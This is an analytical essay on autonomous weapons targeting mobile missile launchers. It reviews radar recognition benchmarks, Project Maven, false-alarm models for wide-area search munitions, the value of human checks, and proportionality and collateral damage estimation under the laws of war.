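| None (random split of the same collection) | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Trained at 15° looking down, tested at 30° | 63.2% |
| Trained at 15°, tested at 45° | 45.1% |
| Trained at 15°, tested at 60° | 21.3% |
| Trained in open settings, tested in cluttered ones | 33.6% |
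| Trained on one sixth of the compass, tested on the rest | 29.0% |

The networks stayed fairly accurate when the radar settings changed, but a change of place or viewpoint cut their accuracy by a third or more. When the software also had to find the vehicle, the best score on a standard measure that combines finding and naming fell from 95.5 in familiar conditions to 37.2 in new settings.

Shaya found that the background is part of the reason accuracy falls in new settings. His network scored 96.8 percent on images from its training settings and 22.8 percent in new ones. When he blacked out the background in both training and testing, the second figure rose to 30.8 percent, but the network still misnamed more than two thirds of the vehicles. He also tried SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, and it reached only 16.8 percent. Liu and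 colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of the other network under the same change of setting, so the ranking depends on how each team trained them. With the background left in, neither team got either network above 23 percent in new settings.

To test the effect of viewing angle, Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and measured how far each test angle was from the nearest training angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent with a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent with 30 and 26 percent with 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Covering more angles might help if there were much more data at each one, but he did not test that.

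An air force can prepare for some of this by photographing its own vehicles from every side, and most real uses are less demanding than testing a network on the five sixths of the compass missing from its training images. But the air force may have only a few satellite pictures of an enemy's newest launcher. The aircraft's downward viewing angle is also known, so Shaya proposes that the system pass the image to an analyst whenever the nearest reference image was taken at too different an angle. This safeguard is easy to use when an analyst is available, but a missile out of contact at the end of its flight could only refrain from attacking.

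The most important result for an attacker concerns gaps in the reference library. Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of the other ten only from another angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, it identified vehicles of those ten types correctly 9 percent of the time, which is worse than the 22.4 percent it achieved when no type had images at the test angle. In about 98 percent of its mistakes, it labelled the vehicle as one of the 30 well-covered types. It did reasonably well on those 30 types (68.6 percent), so a user who checked only them would have had little warning. If the well-covered types were an enemy's launchers and the poorly covered ones were local lorries, this error could lead an attacker to mistake lorries for launchers and kill their drivers. Shaya describes these mistakes as confident, but he counted only which label ranked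 highest, so a strict confidence threshold might still catch some of them.

These percentages don't directly measure how well a network tells military vehicles from civilian ones. Mistaking one small hatchback for another counts as an error in ATRNet-STAR, but it would not matter to an attacker. Telling a tank from a car should be much easier than telling 40 civilian models apart. Liu and colleagues also tested networks on their 40 types and MSTAR's ten together, and the best scored 85.2 percent. Part of the drop from 96.4 percent probably comes from having about a quarter as many training images. They do not report how many of the mistakes confused a military vehicle with a civilian one. Even a perfect separation of the two groups would prove little, because a network could separate them by the texture of the image. The army vehicles were imaged on grass by an American radar in the 1990s,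 and the civilian ones by a sharper Chinese radar thirty years later.

Other public radar images of military vehicles are scarce. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses a Chinese set with nine categories, recorded in March and July 2022. The set allows tests across seasons but contains no civilian traffic. None of these collections provides the test that would bear directly on the legal duty, in which the same sensor records army vehicles and local traffic in a place the network has never seen.

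They also leave out conditions that matter for mobile targets. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR were stationary and well apart, mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. A moving vehicle blurs in this kind of radar image because the processing assumes that nothing in the scene moves, and the 2025 survey lists this blurring among the field's main problems.

### People and software on the same pictures

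The best-known military use of recognition software on camera images is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse video from drones. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

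"More than half wrong" is the share of alerts that were false, which depends on the threshold and on how many harmless objects pass in front of the camera, so it cannot be compared directly with the benchmark scores. It also describes software from the project's early years. The raid is one anecdote, but it shows that people and software can miss different things, so using both may find more than either alone.

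Later versions remained sensitive to conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, and the soldiers and developers improved it together. Probasco gives no figures for the drop. It is encouraging that the soldiers noticed, but they could do so because people were checking the output, and nobody would be checking it in an aircraft attacking by itself.

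*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the current system. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite images, and a person reviews the label. CSIS gives no accuracy figures but does explain why the Pentagon wants the software. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. In a search on that scale, if software doesn't check an image, usually nobody does. Verification involves only one vehicle that has already been found, so a person can often look at it.

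Trsek argued that the fair standard for a machine is human performance, since people also make mistakes. His main example is from April 1994, when two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters as Soviet-made Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an American radar aircraft knew about the friendly helicopters but failed to tell the pilots. Either better recognition of the helicopters' shape or a radio call might have prevented the attack.

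Applying Trsek's standard requires showing the same images to people and to software, giving both a realistic amount of time, and knowing the true answer for each image. One remembered case of friendly fire cannot establish that "the machine can't be worse than a human", as a Maven team member told Manson. The comparison would also have to include unfamiliar places and bad weather, because the result could easily reverse there. A person who has seen tanks only in fields will normally still recognise one in a factory yard, but the radar benchmarks suggest that a network may not.

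### Decoys and camouflage

The treaty allows decoys and camouflage as ruses of war. Decoys cause false alarms, while camouflage causes missed targets. Lowering the threshold for identifying a vehicle as a launcher catches more camouflaged launchers but also lets in more decoys.

Public measurements of how decoys and camouflage affect recognition software are hard to find. None of the seven ATRNet-STAR tests includes a decoy or a camouflage net. The closest substitute is woodland, where trees hide parts of the vehicle and add their own reflections. Liu and colleagues trained ten networks in open settings and tested them in woodland. Seven scored below 7 percent, and the best reached 27.6 percent. Shaya got 20 percent from a network of the same design as one of those seven, so the size of the drop depends partly on the training. The vehicles were ordinary parked ones that nobody had tried to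 hide.

The best evidence on decoys is still about people. Some of the Iraqi decoys, for example, fooled UN inspectors at short range. Software trained on the shape of a launcher would presumably be fooled too, because a good decoy has that shape. A person might notice that no crew has come near the decoy all day, or that it left no tyre tracks. Software could also use such clues, but only if it followed the scene over time instead of judging single images.

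An attacker who strikes a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon but does no legal harm. Civilians are in greater danger when the decoy stands close to them, or when attackers become so used to unusual shapes that they mistake a tanker lorry for another launcher.

### Simple and difficult objects

In its 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence roughly divided objects into "simple" and "difficult" ones for automatic recognition. A tank in an uncluttered setting or a particular class of warship was simple, while an individual in a crowd or a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic was difficult. The ministry wrote that some ability to recognise simple objects already existed, and it expected software to manage difficult ones later.

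The benchmarks support the first half of that claim, but only if the network has seen the target type from a similar angle against similar ground. A known type in the open is then a simple object, and scores of 96 to 99 percent are normal. The same tank may become a difficult object in a factory yard or from a much steeper angle. Whether an object is simple therefore depends on how well the target and its surroundings match the training data. The planners of 2011 mentioned clutter but not the training data, which mattered less when engineers still wrote many of the recognition rules by hand.

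A military vehicle in a queue of traffic is difficult to pick out because the software has to separate it from the vehicles close in front and behind. The ATRNet-STAR tests do not measure this, because they keep vehicles apart. The software also has to find a particular vehicle, such as the lorry that fired a rocket ten minutes ago, among others of the same model. Recognising a vehicle's type, however accurately, does not show which lorry fired. A sensor that has followed the lorry without a break since the launch does help, because it does not have to recognise the lorry again.

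Despite these difficulties, many of the most important targets look like nothing civilian. Examples are a launcher with a ten-metre missile pointing at the sky and a large air defence radar. Some weapons recognise radars by their emissions and hardly need an image. Similarly, Trsek thought in 2014 that machines were not ready to tell fighters from civilians but had proved able to discriminate between "things", such as tanks, surface-to-air missile systems and fighter aircraft.

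A missile launcher is easier to recognise when it is about to fire than an hour earlier, when the missile is lying flat under a tarpaulin. The Soviet Scud launcher is built on the eight-wheeled MAZ-543 lorry, whose chassis was also used for airport fire engines. In 1991 American aircrews attacked tanker lorries that they had mistaken for launchers. Waiting until the missile is upright reduces this difficulty, but leaves only minutes or seconds for every other step in the attack.

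Recognising a large, unusual weapon such as a ballistic missile launcher also largely establishes that it is a military target, because nobody uses one to carry civilian goods or evacuate the wounded. It could still be a decoy, a wreck or a captured vehicle, but there are fewer possibilities to rule out than with an army lorry. The case for letting software verify a target is therefore strongest for a few such weapons in open country, and much weaker for pickups, lorries and troop carriers, whose status depends on who is inside.

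## False alarms when a wide area is searched

Even software that is very good at recognising a launcher in open country will sometimes mistake another vehicle for one. An aircraft that searches a wide area by itself applies the software to every vehicle it passes and attacks the first one classified as a target. If the software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, the chance that the vehicle attacked is the wrong one can be far higher than one in a hundred.

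Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out how to calculate that chance in the early 2000s, while studying wide area search munitions. These are small aircraft that look for a target and are lost when they attack it. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) derived the central formula. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the full set of formulas used below and credits the original version to a 2004 chapter by Jacques and Pachter.

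### The model

One real target is somewhere in an area *A*, with every point equally likely. Civilian vehicles are scattered at random around it, with an average of *d* per square kilometre. The software recognises the real target with probability *p* and mistakes each civilian vehicle for the target with probability *f*. The aircraft sweeps the area once and attacks the first vehicle that the software identifies as the target.

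If the aircraft covered the whole area without attacking anything, it would pass *dA* civilian vehicles on average, and the software would raise *x* = *fdA* false alarms.

If the area is divided into *n* equal strips, each narrow enough to hold at most one false alarm, the chance of a false alarm in any one strip is *x*/*n*. The chance of no false alarm in the whole area is then (1 − *x*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*x*) as the strips get narrower. By the same reasoning, the chance of no false alarm in the first fraction *u* of the sweep is e^(−*xu*).

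The target is equally likely to turn up at any stage of the sweep. The chance that the aircraft reaches it before any false alarm is therefore the average of e^(−*xu*) as *u* runs from 0 to 1, which is (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*. The software must then recognise the target, so:

- chance of attacking the real target = *p*(1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*
- chance of no attack = (1 − *p*)e^(−*x*), because the software must miss the real target and raise no false alarm anywhere
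- chance of attacking a wrong vehicle = 1 minus the other two.

### A launcher among 280 civilian vehicles

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose a launcher fired ten minutes ago and can drive across open country at 40 kilometres an hour. It could now be anywhere within an area of 140 square kilometres. That area has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or 280 in all. The software recognises the launcher 90 percent of the time and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for it.

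That gives *x* = 2.8. The aircraft attacks the launcher about 30 percent of the time, a civilian vehicle about 69 percent of the time, and nothing in the remaining 1 percent of cases. Software that never missed a launcher would raise the 30 percent only to 34 percent, because in most searches a false alarm would still come before the aircraft reached the launcher.

If the software only reported vehicles and left the attack to somebody else, a full sweep would produce an average of 2.8 false alerts and 0.9 correct ones. Three quarters of the alerts would be false, although the software classifies 99 percent of civilian vehicles correctly. For the same reason, Project Maven may have had a fairly low error rate per object even though its early users found more than half of its detections wrong.

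The formulas assume that the launcher is still in the area, as Jacques points out. If it has left, the aircraft can only attack a wrong vehicle or nothing, and the chance of a wrong attack rises to 1 − e^(−*x*), or 94 percent. The formulas also assume that an attack ends the search. An aircraft with enough weapons to keep attacking until the end of the sweep would attack the launcher 90 percent of the time, but also 2.8 civilian vehicles on average.

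Other assumptions fit a mobile target less well. Kish and colleagues modelled stationary targets, but a moving launcher can enter ground the aircraft has already searched. Real traffic also bunches on roads instead of spreading out evenly. Heavy launchers use the same roads; if they avoided traffic, bunching would make the model too pessimistic. An aircraft that searches only the roads covers much less ground but still passes most of the civilian vehicles.

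### What lowers the risk

Since *x* is the product of the error rate, the traffic density and the area, halving any one of them halves *x*. The table shows the effect of changing one at a time, with *p* kept at 90 percent.

| Change to the example | False alarms expected (*x*) | Launcher attacked | Wrong vehicle attacked | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| Search after 5 minutes (35 km²) | 0.7 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
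| Search after 2 minutes (6 km²) | 0.12 | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| Desert (1 vehicle per 10 km²) | 0.14 | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Edge of a town (20 vehicles per km²) | 28 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Better software (*f* = 0.1%) | 0.28 | 78% | 14% | 8% |

Starting the search after two minutes instead of ten cuts the chance of a wrong attack from 69 percent to 6 percent, while software with a tenth of the errors cuts it only to 14 percent. Kish and colleagues found another reason to keep the search small. In one of their examples, the target was probably near the centre of a very large circle, and the munition had to search the whole circle with one fixed threshold. When they limited the chance of a wrong attack to 20 percent, the chance of hitting the target fell below 6 percent. The chance of a hit was much higher if the munition could stop searching the outer part of the circle, where it would meet many false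 targets and hardly ever the real one.

The rate of false attacks depends as much on where the weapon searches as on its software. Jacques expected far fewer false attacks in a search for a Scud launcher in the desert than in a search for a command van around a motorway junction. There are more vehicles near the van, and more of them resemble it. A false alarm rate measured on a desert test range is therefore a poor guide to the same weapon's rate near a town. Jacques also reports that earlier analyses found the rate of false attacks to be the most important single factor in whether these munitions succeed.

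A stricter threshold lowers *f* too, but it also lowers *p*. In another example from Kish and colleagues, the munition meets 25 false targets on average. A commander who cared only about destroying the real target would choose the threshold with the best chance of hitting it, 54 percent, but that threshold carries a 32 percent chance of hitting a false one. Limiting that risk to 20 percent reduces the chance of hitting the real target to 48 percent.

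To keep the chance of a wrong attack below 1 percent in the launcher example, the software could mistake no more than about one civilian vehicle in 15,000 for a launcher. The public radar benchmarks do not measure this rate directly, but there is little reason to expect it from networks that misname most vehicles in unfamiliar places. It would also be hard to prove, because testers who wanted 95 percent confidence would have to show the software about 45,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Thousands of pictures of the same forty vehicles would not count as that many separate trials.

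### Adding a human check

Now suppose that a person checks each vehicle the software flags before any attack, rejecting 90 percent of the false alarms and accepting 95 percent of the correct detections. With the original software, the effective error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent and the effective detection rate from 90 to 85.5 percent. The aircraft then attacks the launcher about 75 percent of the time, a civilian vehicle 14 percent and nothing 11 percent.

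The check protects the civilians as well as software that made a tenth as many errors would. It takes little work, because in a full sweep the person would judge fewer than four vehicles on average, instead of 281.

The benefit comes from having two different judges, who must both mistake the same civilian vehicle for a launcher before anybody attacks it. People do not have to be better than the software at recognising launchers. The person in the example wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten. If someone searched the whole area without software and made that mistake with one civilian vehicle in ten, only about 3 percent of their attacks would be on the launcher.

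Jacques simulated a similar arrangement in which a second munition, instead of a person, had to confirm each target. Where false alarms were common, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20 to 49 percent. Where they were a tenth as common, it lowered the chance from 72 to 70 percent, because the second munition sometimes rejected the real target. When false alarms are rare, as in an empty desert, a check still protects the few civilians there, though a force that counts only destroyed launchers might drop it. In the two-minute search in the table, a human check would leave the chance of hitting the launcher at about 85 percent and cut the chance of a wrong attack from 6 percent to under 1 percent.

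### When both make the same mistake

All of these gains assume independence, meaning that a vehicle that fools the software is no more likely than any other civilian vehicle to fool the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls this an idealised setting, in which neither judge sees the other's output. Even then, the same thing in a poor image can mislead both the software and the person, such as a lorry carrying a long pipe.

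Suppose 28 of the 280 civilian vehicles look like launchers in the available images. The software mistakes a tenth of these for launchers and none of the others, so its overall error rate is still 1 percent. The person mistakes 55 percent of the look-alikes and 5 percent of the others, or 10 percent overall. Testing the two separately would give the same error rates as before. But every false alarm that reaches the person is now a look-alike, and the person accepts more than half of them. The chance of attacking a civilian vehicle therefore rises from 14 percent to 53 percent.

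Jacques showed the same effect for two munitions. In his example, each attacks 10 percent of the non-targets it meets on average, but some kinds are more easily mistaken for targets than others. Once one munition has mistaken an object for a target, the chance that the second will do the same rises to 14.5 percent. But he assumed that errors were independent when he calculated the benefit of confirmation, so he probably overstated it.

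An American experiment gives some evidence of how detection software affects people's accuracy. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), twelve volunteers viewed 180 radar images, once unmarked and once with four boxes drawn by detection software. Every image contained a real Scud launcher and two support vehicles, and the volunteers had to point to the launcher. They were right 79 percent of the time both with and without the boxes. With the boxes, they scored 88 percent when the software had boxed all three vehicles and 71 percent when all four boxes were on empty background.

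See and colleagues concluded that wholly false cues are worse than no help. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because the 79 percent figure covers all the images and the 71 percent figure covers only the third on which the software had failed. Those images may have been harder for everybody. Under either explanation, people did worse where the software did worse, which counts against the assumption that their errors are independent.

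The effect depended on the background. In open ground, the volunteers scored 100 percent when all the boxes were wrong, slightly above their 95 percent on all open-ground images without boxes. When all the boxes were wrong, they scored 61 percent beside a line of trees and 51 percent among scattered pines, compared with 80 and 63 percent on all images of those places without boxes. A human check may therefore be most independent of the software in open country and weakest in clutter, where the software also makes more mistakes. The experiment did not test the check directly, because every image contained a launcher and the volunteers never had to reject an image without one.

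More recent work on ordinary images also finds that people and programs make some of the same mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition programs, measured this overlap at between 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical patterns of error. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. The correlation between human and machine correctness was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another. If the same holds for military images, a person is a much better second judge than another program of the same kind, though not a fully independent one.

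The person may also give the software's label too much weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which people treat the machine's opinion as separate evidence although it rests partly on what they have already seen, and so count the same misleading shape twice. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), this can make the person and machine together less accurate than the person alone.

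The most direct remedy is to give the person information that the software did not have, such as a view from another side, a picture from a different kind of camera or a report from troops nearby. Jacques likewise recommended that munitions approach from different directions so that they would make fewer of the same mistakes. Getting a second view takes time, and the launcher may move in the meantime. A two-minute delay would enlarge the search area from 140 to about 200 square kilometres and raise the chance of a wrong attack, with a fully independent check, from 14 to 20 percent. That is still far below the 53 percent chance when the person sees only the image that the software misidentified.

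## Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive

An attack on a launcher can be unlawful even when the target has been identified beyond doubt. If the launcher stops beside 40 people queuing for bread, somebody has to decide whether destroying it would justify the likely deaths in the queue. The proportionality rule of Additional Protocol I requires this judgement but sets no numerical threshold.

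Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, follows the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso in splitting this judgement into three parts. The attacker estimates the civilian harm, assesses the military advantage, and decides whether the harm would be excessive relative to the advantage. One person need not do all three, and commanders already rely on analysts to estimate the harm. Under the main proposals for lawful autonomous attack, people would assess the advantage and set how much harm is acceptable before launch, and the machine would estimate the harm when it reached the target.

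### Harm, advantage and excess

The estimate of harm is a prediction about one weapon used against one target at a particular place and time. It covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Zając would also count indirect deaths, for example when an attack cuts off a city's electricity and sick people cannot call an ambulance. He accepts that some lawyers read the treaty more narrowly.

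Military advantage is harder to measure. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol, which Zając quotes, limits it to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening the enemy's armed forces. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire stops that missile and prevents later launches. An hour later the launcher may be returning empty, and destroying it would only prevent later launches. If the enemy has run out of missiles, destroying the launcher gains little, but a crew watching it cannot see that.

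Deciding what is excessive is harder still, because there is no common unit for comparing the value of destroying a launcher with the loss of civilian lives. Zając asks whether it is acceptable to kill two civilians along with three enemy soldiers. He thinks it might be in fierce urban fighting but usually not elsewhere, and he doubts that it would break the law in either case. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who suggests that a country should give roughly equal weight to the lives of its own soldiers and enemy civilians, but adds that the comparison cannot be exact. People agree much more readily about extreme cases, such as killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank, which nearly everyone would call excessive.

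The law favours the attacker in the wide area between the extremes. "Excessive" is a weaker restriction than "disproportionate", and close cases do not count as violations. The legal philosopher Adil Haque has proposed a stricter moral rule, under which soldiers should hold fire unless the attack is clearly proportionate. Zając thinks autonomous weapons could satisfy even this rule in the situations he describes.

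### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information reasonably available at the time. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) points out that if an attacker reasonably expected five civilian deaths but caused fifteen, only the five count in judging whether the harm was excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, wrote the article in reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

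The standard allows commanders to reach different judgements. According to the Red Cross commentary, they have a fairly broad margin of judgement and must above all use common sense and good faith. But good faith does not excuse a foolish judgement, so a commander who sincerely overrates a useless hill cannot use its supposed value to justify civilian deaths. Zając cites evidence that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of their own plans and to value their soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians, so the margin usually works in the military's favour.

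A program has neither good faith nor common sense, so the standard has to apply to the people who launch it. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this. In their view, the human decisions to send the weapon into a particular area and to give it particular limits are the proportionality judgement, and those people remain responsible for it. (Who answers when several people and a program have each contributed is a separate question, which belongs with the rules on human control.)

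### How American forces estimate collateral damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by newer editions, divides the estimate into five levels. Analysts first analyze the target and its surroundings. They then make a general analysis for guided weapons, a more specific one for the weapon they have in mind, and a refined one that considers ways of reducing the harm. They estimate casualties at the fifth level. An analyst who can rule out harm to civilians at an early level can skip the rest.

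The method relies heavily on tables. Each weapon has a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which it may harm people or damage buildings. Population tables give the number of people to expect in a certain kind of place. Other tables give each class of weapon a casualty factor, which converts the number of people exposed into a number of casualties. Commanders also keep a list of sites that nobody may attack, with each site's position and outline.

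An earlier edition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) sets out who and what the analysts must protect. Schools, hospitals, refugee camps and dams are in the most sensitive category. Houses, markets, petrol stations and any building whose purpose is unknown are in another. Analysts must count civilians who work at a site with both military and civilian uses, and people whom the enemy has forced to stand near a target as human shields. If it is unclear whether someone is acting as a shield willingly, analysts must treat that person as protected.

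The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) qualify analysts in a five-day course, with about 18 hours of lectures and 12 of exercises. The course mostly teaches a fixed procedure, which helps explain why even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that software can do the basic calculation. Software already does part of this calculation for human staffs.

Schmitt (2012), in *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that the expected number of civilian casualties determined who could approve a planned attack, and that these approval levels were a matter of policy. The estimate does not determine whether an attack is lawful. For years, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" set the highest number of civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking someone more senior. It was zero in some operations and reportedly as high as thirty in others. The Pentagon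 dropped it from its doctrine in 2018.

The estimate is also not always accurate. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate the method wherever its estimates are consistently too high or too low. An estimate that is too low endangers civilians, while one that is too high can stop a force from making a lawful attack.

The full procedure also takes time that a force hunting a launcher may not have. Schmitt writes that the normal targeting cycle in Afghanistan typically took 48 hours, and that most armed drone attacks were on targets that had to be attacked sooner. For these attacks, officers in an operations centre had to judge the likely civilian harm from live video and whatever other intelligence they could get quickly.

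### When the launcher stops beside a queue

Suppose a commander approves an attack on a launcher in an empty field. The weapon can hurt people within 50 metres, a circle of about 7,850 square metres. The population table lists 20 people per square kilometre for farmland, which makes 0.16 people inside the circle. If the weapon injures or kills half of those exposed, the estimate is 0.08 casualties.

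The launcher then drives into a village and stops outside a bakery, where 40 people are queuing within the 50 metres. The same calculation now gives 20 casualties, about 250 times the earlier estimate. These figures are invented, but the increase is typical of how much a short drive can change an estimate.

| Input | In the field | Beside the queue | How to update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger radius of the weapon | 50 m | 50 m, though walls may change it | Mostly unnecessary |
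| Buildings nearby | None | Bakery and houses | Look up a stored map |
| People within the radius | 0.16 | 40 | Look at the scene |
| Expected casualties | 0.08 | 20 | Calculate again |
| Military advantage | One loaded launcher | The same, unless it has fired | Look at the scene and check new intelligence |
| Who may approve | Local commander | Perhaps someone more senior | Ask |

At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher travels 50 metres in less than five seconds. If a weapon takes a minute to arrive, the launcher can be almost 700 metres from where it was when the crew released the weapon. The estimate of civilian harm from attacking a mobile target therefore has to be repeated until the last moment at which a person or a machine can still stop the attack.

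Software can do most of the updating. An aircraft can carry a map of every hospital and pumping station in the district and recalculate the blast in a fraction of a second. But a population table only gives an average for a type of place. If the bakery opened late this morning and half the village is waiting outside, the aircraft has to detect the crowd with its sensors.

Zając describes collateral damage estimation as physics rather than ethics, and Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a machine could do it from objective data. Both descriptions fit the blast well, but counting people under an awning from a steep angle requires the machine to recognise them, and recognition software can fail badly in unfamiliar places. Even a person may be unable to tell whether those in the queue are villagers or soldiers out of uniform. Article 50 requires the attacker to treat people as civilians when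 in doubt, and Schmitt and Thurnher apply this rule to the proportionality judgement too.

The launcher's missile contains fuel and explosive, which may go off when the weapon hits and hurt people well outside the 50 metres. Damage models often leave out such secondary explosions.

### Limits that people set in advance

In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to judge military advantage by themselves, because battles change so quickly. They proposed that a person decide beforehand how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a certain type of target. The weapon would then estimate the harm on the spot and attack only if the estimate was within that limit.

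A fixed limit has to be very conservative because it must be right in every situation the weapon might meet. For example, they think one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If the fighting dies down and a tank no longer justifies any civilian death, the commander should not launch the weapon.

An adjustable limit on civilian harm would allow more attacks. The commander could set it just before launch or change it by radio during the flight. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected later systems to raise or lower it by preset rules, for example accepting more harm when the tank is in a large group or driving towards the front. They argue that precision is unnecessary, because the law requires people to be reasonable and does not expect perfection from them or their machines.

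Zając has developed this into three ways of using autonomous weapons that don't require the weapons to judge what is excessive. His argument is ethical, though it starts from the legal rule. He was not writing specifically about missile launchers, which are a demanding test of all three.

The simplest way to avoid having to weigh civilian harm is to use the weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this covers almost all targets in the air, most at sea, and a fair number in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the weapon must be unable to leave the area and arguably needs a time limit too, because few places are always free of civilians.

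Confining the weapon to an area declared free of civilians works well against a launcher in the desert until the launcher drives into a village. The weapon must then stay behind, which protects the villagers but lets the launcher escape. An enemy who knows the rule will park near people whenever possible. There may also be civilians in the desert. At one civilian vehicle per ten square kilometres, the search area used earlier for a launcher with a ten-minute lead would contain 14. A family camping beside the launcher would also be in danger unless the weapon could recognise them and hold its fire, so declaring an area free of civilians does not remove the need to check for them.

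Commanders could also make the judgement for one particular target, such as a launcher, shortly before the attack. They would decide how much destroying it is worth, set a limit on civilian harm, and have the weapon attack only if its own estimate of that harm stays below the limit. Zając points out that human pilots already attack on these terms. A general often knows much better than a pilot why a target matters, so the pilot may have no good reason to revise the general's judgement unless the harm turns out to be extreme.

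Such a judgement is valid only for a limited time. In Zając's examples, a railway link that supplies the enemy will probably be as important tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour. A missile launcher can lose much of its value as soon as it fires. If the commander accepted up to three civilian deaths to stop the missile, that limit is too high once the missile has been launched. The commander could give the weapon two limits, with the lower one for a launcher that has fired, but the weapon would then have to distinguish a loaded launcher from an empty one. If the launcher were beside the bakery, either limit would prevent the attack, provided the weapon counted the people in the queue roughly correctly.

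The third option, and the most disputed, is what Zając calls a "price tag". Every few days, commanders and their staffs would decide how much civilian harm is acceptable for a class of target, such as tanks or air defence vehicles, in one sector of the front. The weapon would then search for targets of that class. Zając argues that destroying a working tank nearly always brings some advantage by wearing down the enemy. The weapon would count only this general advantage and ignore anything specific to the situation, such as whether the tank is blocking a vital road. It would therefore tend to underestimate the advantage and attack less often than a person would.

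This is a good argument as long as the target works. If the target is a decoy or an abandoned vehicle, the weapon would overestimate the advantage instead. Zając accepts that the weapon may attack abandoned equipment, and says that commanders must allow for its known errors. With launchers, the allowance could be large. Suppose a commander would accept four civilian deaths for destroying a real, loaded launcher, but only a quarter of the objects the weapon attacks are likely to be real, loaded launchers. On a simple calculation, the limit should fall to one death per attack. The hunt for Iraqi Scuds suggests that the share of real launchers could be smaller than a quarter, and that the attacker might not learn the true share until after the war.

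A preset limit on civilian deaths per target applies to every attack. If a weapon system is allowed to cause one civilian death for each tank and attacks 200 tanks, it could kill 200 civilians without anyone having considered any of those deaths individually. A commander who saw the total growing might lower the limit, but only if reports came back between attacks.

### What a limit leaves out

Critics object that a limit set in advance cannot keep up with the battle. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves give the example that five civilian deaths may be acceptable for destroying a command post early in a war, but not for destroying the same post when the enemy is close to defeat. The legal scholar Markus Wagner argues that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając replies that this is true of a figure fixed years ahead but often not of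 one fixed an hour ahead. Otherwise commanders could not lawfully use artillery or torpedoes either, because time passes between firing and impact.

Assigning a target's military value in advance works for a tank at the front, whose value changes slowly. But a shell is in the air for only a minute or so, while an assigned value might be used for days, which leaves more time for circumstances to change. For a launcher, the method works only if someone has worked out beforehand which changes matter and the weapon can detect them. An image of the launcher would not show that the two governments had agreed on a ceasefire ten minutes earlier.

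Human Rights Watch made a deeper objection in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote. It argued that proportionality takes more than balancing quantities, and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the psychological processes behind human judgement. Amoroso similarly rejects assigning each target a value in civilian lives, because this reduces the judgement to arithmetic. He quotes the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote that one cannot say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians.

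Zając answers that nobody needs an exact number. People could not apply the rule at all unless they agreed at least that killing one hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive and that killing one often is not. A limit only has to be low enough to be clearly acceptable. He compares setting such a limit to medical triage and vaccine distribution, where experts write rules in advance and nobody thinks it inhuman to follow them.

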